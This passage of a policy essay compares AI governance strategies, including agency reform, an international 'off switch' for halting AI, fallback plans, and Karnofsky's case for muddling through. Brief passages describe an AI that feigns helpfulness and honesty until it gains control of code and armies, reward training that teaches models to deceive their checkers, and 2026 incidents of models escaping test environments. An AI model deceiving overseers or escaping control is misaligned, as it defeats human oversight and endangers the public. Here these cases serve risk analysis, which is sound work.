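- **Whistleblowers.** California's SB 53 protects only some employees, those who work on catastrophic risks. A federal bill would protect people who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law.
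- **Definitions that an agency can update.** SB-1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its best system.
- **Staff.** Agencies would pay more, hire faster and keep a reserve of private experts to call on in an emergency.
- **Security.** The government would write voluntary standards for AI developers and could require companies to meet them to win federal contracts.

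Winter and Bullock answer the objection that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them by saying that most of their measures only gather information or expertise, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They take the danger of government abuse more seriously, so they leave out wider emergency powers. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a case of a government turning such powers on a company over a contract. They also suggest banning officials from using AI that would carry out illegal orders. They argue that leaving the job to private regulators would still require a competent government office to license them.

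Most of this work would fall to Congress, which is a weak point. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023 and that the federal government has failed to pass AI legislation. They also concede that the United States and the EU are struggling to hire AI experts. Their strategy therefore relies on Congress acting on AI before a crisis, which it has not yet done. Supervision may also be harder than they hope. A reader of a shorter version by Bullock (2026) pointed out that in June the Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now remove at will.

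Congress would find it much easier to enlarge an agency than to ratify a treaty, and some of the work doesn't need Congress. Agencies can write voluntary standards, and states can require companies to publish their safety policies, as California and New York already do.

### An off switch and someone to press it

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that people who reject a halt today could still support building the *Off Switch*, the infrastructure for stopping dangerous AI worldwide, because it would also help against terrorists or an escaped AI system.

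A halt might have three stages. Governments would first deal with any emergency, then pause dangerous development for months or years while they prepared a more durable moratorium, and finally keep that moratorium in place for years or decades. A first version of the switch might cover only the United States. One question in the agenda is whether a president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, and under which laws. A few good lawyers could make progress on that question now, without any new institution.

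*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that a halt might use and grades how ready the technology is.

| Technological readiness | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High: no technological hurdles | 15 | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres; protecting whistleblowers |
| Medium: needs significant effort | 12 | Securing model weights; inspecting chip factories |
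| Low: not even a working prototype | 8 | Chips that report their own location; AI systems that audit AI development |

They conclude that most plans for a halt rely on some measures from the bottom row. For the 15 measures in the top row, the obstacles are political and institutional. Tracking chip shipments, for example, requires no new technology, but somebody needs the authority to demand the sales records and a reason to ask for them.

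Barnett and colleagues describe a plan in which governments would stop the production of new AI chips. It needs unusually little institutional machinery. Advanced chips come from a few dozen large, fragile factories, and rival states could use satellite images and electricity use to check that a factory had shut down, without foreign inspectors having to work out what a data centre was computing. But the plan works only if governments adopt it before the world has enough chips for dangerous AI. In 2025, they cited forecasts that the stock would grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

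Governments can lose options by waiting. Every new data centre makes a ban on chip production less useful, and no agency can recall a dangerous model once someone has published its weights. Winter and Bullock would delay strict rules until the need is clear, but by then some of the rules they wanted to keep available might no longer work.

The two proposals also conflict over emergency powers. Somebody must have the authority to order a halt quickly, and Winter and Bullock decline to expand that kind of authority. MIRI's researchers hope that shared control by several countries would make abuse of the switch less likely, but they have not settled who would control it. They consider persuading decision-makers the hardest part of building it. The switch would be very useful to a government that became alarmed and needed to act within days, but it would not convince a government of the danger.

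### Routes that fail for different reasons

A plan can also include routes that don't need the same people to cooperate. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Dickens calls a plan "depth-first" if it follows one path and every step has to work. In a "breadth-first" plan, action X depends on condition A, action Y works without A but needs B, and action Z works without A or B but needs C. Dickens thinks variety matters most when choosing between whole strategies, and wants companies to publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed.

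*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will they need. Plan A uses strong international cooperation to gain about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for this work. Plan D has only a small team inside a company, with little support and limited computing power. Each later plan is a fallback if the will for the previous one is missing, but it leaves less time.

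Routes that look very different can depend on the same actor. A national project and an international halt both need a US government alarmed enough to take control of AI development. Supporters of the two disagree about almost everything, so someone who works on both may overestimate how much they have spread their risk. The table gives a rough judgement of which routes could still go ahead if one party refused to help.

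| Route | Washington refuses | Beijing refuses | Leading companies refuse to slow down voluntarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | No | No | Yes, if governments compel them |
| US national project | No | Yes, while the American lead lasts | Yes, if the government takes over |
| Agreed slowdown among American companies | Doubtful, because of competition law | Yes, while the American lead lasts | No |
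| Safety team inside one company | Yes | Yes | Yes, with very little time |

If Washington refuses, only the safety team is sure to be able to continue. The earlier arithmetic showed how much less three routes can help when more than one needs a willing government. A single disaster might make the first two routes possible, and a long period without a disaster might prevent both.

A separate route must rely on a different decision-maker, or at least a different reason to act. American states are one such decision-maker, and they have passed AI laws while Congress has not. In 2025, Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban partly because they thought Congress was unlikely to repeal it or replace the state laws with anything substantial. Defending the states' right to legislate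 keeps open a route that doesn't depend on an alarmed president, although no state can make a deal with China.

Choosing one strategy can also rule out another. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares cooperative development, a race for strategic advantage and a global moratorium. It rates cooperation as the most flexible, the race as the most dangerous in itself and a moratorium as the hardest to make work. If a government starts with the race, its rival may no longer believe a later offer to cooperate. This is a reason to start with the strategy that is easiest to abandon, if the choice is otherwise close.

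Even a broad plan needs some time and some warning. A commenter under Dickens's essay described the worst case, in which a 16-hour training run produces a wildly superhuman system without warning. The commenter thought this was unlikely given the evidence on how AI improves, but if it did happen, all the routes in the table would fail.

### Policies that help under many strategies

Better security at AI developers is the clearest example of a policy worth pursuing before anyone knows which route will work. Delaney and colleagues favour it under almost all their strategies. Barnett and colleagues think most of the plans they examined require limiting access to models, through security and restrictions on open release. The main exception is deterrence by sabotage, which works only if rivals can see and disrupt a project.

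CFG's *AI Preparedness* tests policies for Europe in a similar way. CFG, the Centre for Future Generations, is a European think tank. Its researchers started with more than forty proposals and judged them against five possible futures:

- AI progress slows down.
- A few companies dominate.
- The United States and China race.
- Governments cooperate after a serious incident or clear evidence of danger.
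- AI takes over AI research.

They kept the twenty policies that did well in all five.

| Policy | Who finds it widely useful | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Better security for weights and methods | Delaney and colleagues; Barnett and colleagues; Winter and Bullock | Developers, with help from intelligence agencies |
| AI experts in government, at close to industry pay | CFG; Winter and Bullock | Legislatures and the agencies that set pay |
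| Tracking AI chips | Barnett and colleagues | Chip makers and export officials |
| Emergency plans for a dangerous AI system | *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Developers and the US government |
| More research on AI safety | CFG | Governments and other funders |

Developers could start on security and emergency plans without waiting for a new law. CFG says that all of its recommendations need technical experts inside government, so hiring deserves special attention. Without such experts, an agency can't write a good security standard or judge whether a company's emergency plan would work.

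A policy that works in every future may still need an actor that is missing in all of them. The first item on CFG's list is unified European capital markets, which CFG considers very urgent but rates low for political feasibility and high for difficulty. CFG also warns against picking single items, because "missing components undermine the whole". By Dickens's standard, that makes the package depth-first. It covers five kinds of AI progress, but it needs the European Commission and the member states to do many hard things together. A package like this would be more useful if each part helped even when the others were not adopted.

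Wide agreement can also be a sign that a policy is mild. Few people object to more testing, for example, but a test prevents harm only if somebody acts on a bad result.

### Relying on the actors as they are

Karnofsky sees hope even without new institutions. In 2023 he noted that his earlier stories of success had relied on a leading AI company and a monitoring organisation making many good choices. He then argued that there was a more than 10% chance of "success without dignity", meaning that the world avoids an AI takeover even if it handles AI badly and nobody has a brilliant new idea.

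Karnofsky's argument has two stages. First, AI of roughly human ability might be fairly easy to align. Companies could use simple checks that they already have commercial reasons to want, such as attacking their own models to find faults or training one AI to argue that another is dangerous. Nobody knows whether that would be enough, but he sees no good reason to be sure it would fail.

Second, well-behaved AI systems would then greatly outnumber dangerous ones and could do a huge amount of work. Safety research wouldn't have to keep up with capabilities forever, because one cheap alignment method that everybody adopted, or one demonstration of danger that persuaded governments, might be enough. Karnofsky compares flawed safety measures to a bed net with holes, which may still prevent malaria.

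Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by July 2025, when he discussed this with Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10, yet thought the odds of a good outcome were roughly even if people stayed reckless. He also said he saw no way to get the risk really low without government policy. His claim was that the absence of the missing actors doesn't guarantee disaster, not that they are unnecessary.

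In an interview, Karnofsky described an approach that can work with companies as they are, in which careful AI companies develop safety measures so cheap that careless competitors will copy them. He compared this to the work of farm animal campaigners, who once concentrated on turning people vegan, then had far more success by pressing food companies to buy only cage-free eggs. Roughly half of the companies' pledges have held, perhaps more. The campaign worked because the change was cheap. Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause, which fits the comparison, since a pause is about the most expensive safety measure there is.

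The unstated requirement is a company that uses its human-level AI for safety. Karnofsky thinks even a few months with such AI could provide millions of person-years of work. For instance, a million copies working ten times as fast as people would do 2.5 million person-years of work in three months. If close rivals leave the company only one month, the total falls to about 830,000, and if the company then chooses to give safety only 5% of the copies, it falls to about 42,000. That is still a great deal of labour, although experiments and human checking would limit what it achieved.

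Karnofsky himself raises one of the strongest objections. The best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to stay helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of their code, companies and armies. There would then be no alarming demonstration to persuade governments, and the simple checks might reveal nothing wrong.

Other critics doubt that AI will stay at human level long enough for that period to be useful. In 2023, Karnofsky considered such a short period plausible but less likely than not. Forecasts from late 2026 make it look more likely than it did then, though researchers still disagree about how much AI will speed up its own progress.

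In 2023, the most capable models learned mostly by predicting human text, with very little training by reward. Karnofsky found this reassuring, because rewarding a system for results that look good can teach it to deceive whoever checks them. He guessed that the situation would get worse, and it has, because developers now do much of their training by rewarding successful answers.

The incidents of 2026, in which models broke out of test environments, support both sides. The damage was limited, companies disclosed what had happened, and outside evaluators at METR investigated the Hugging Face case. This is roughly what muddling through would look like at an early stage. But the US government responded to the incidents with a voluntary accord, which is discouraging for plans that rely on a clear demonstration of danger to produce strong rules.

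Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, objects to this attitude. The Apollo programme took its engineering far more seriously than AI companies take alignment, and research on capabilities gets about 100 times as much investment as research on alignment. Dickens puts the chance of human extinction at 25% or more on the present course, which is compatible with Karnofsky's roughly even odds of a good outcome. They disagree less about the odds, which nobody would accept when boarding an aircraft, than about whether to find them encouraging.

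Karnofsky's argument is a good answer to fatalism because it gives people reasons to make small improvements even if no treaty or national project ever appears. But the remaining risk is so large that the argument doesn't justify giving up on building the missing actors.

### One plan step, rewritten

Suppose a developer's safety plan says, "Before we hand most of our research to AI, the government will check our safety argument and stop us if it is inadequate." No American agency can do this in December 2026. The developer could revise the step as in the following example, which uses invented but realistic details.

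| Part of the revision | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Actor | The federal centre that tests frontier AI |
| Missing capacity | Legal power to refuse, and enough staff who can find flaws in a long technical argument |
| Needed-by date | The end of 2027, or sooner if AI is about to take over most of the company's research |
| Shaping action | From January 2027, give the centre real safety arguments to practise on, and press Congress for a larger budget and the power to refuse |
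| Hedging action | Arrange for two outside evaluators to do the check, and publish a rule that research stays in human hands until both accept the argument |
| Signpost | By June 30, 2027, the centre has examined one argument in full, and one chamber of Congress has passed a bill giving it the power to refuse |

The needed-by date refers to the automation of AI research because the company can measure its progress towards that. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky recommends tying promises to this threshold. Companies try to automate their own research every day, so they learn how close they are without a special experiment, whereas nobody makes a comparable effort to find out how well AI can design robots.

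The date of the signpost depends on how long the hedge takes to prepare. If the outside evaluators need six months to learn the company's systems, the company has to know by the end of June whether it will need them. If the signpost were set for December, the company would learn of the failure too late to respond.

The new step would read: "The federal testing centre will check our safety argument by the end of 2027 if it has the power and staff to do so. If it has not met our two conditions by June 30, two outside evaluators will do the check, and we will not hand over our research until both evaluators are satisfied."

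This version is less comforting than the original, but a reader can tell who is supposed to act and when the company will change course. It still relies on the company to keep its own rule, which an executive could rewrite under pressure. The company should also state in advance what it will do if a competitor hands its research over to AI first, since that is when the company will most want to abandon the check.
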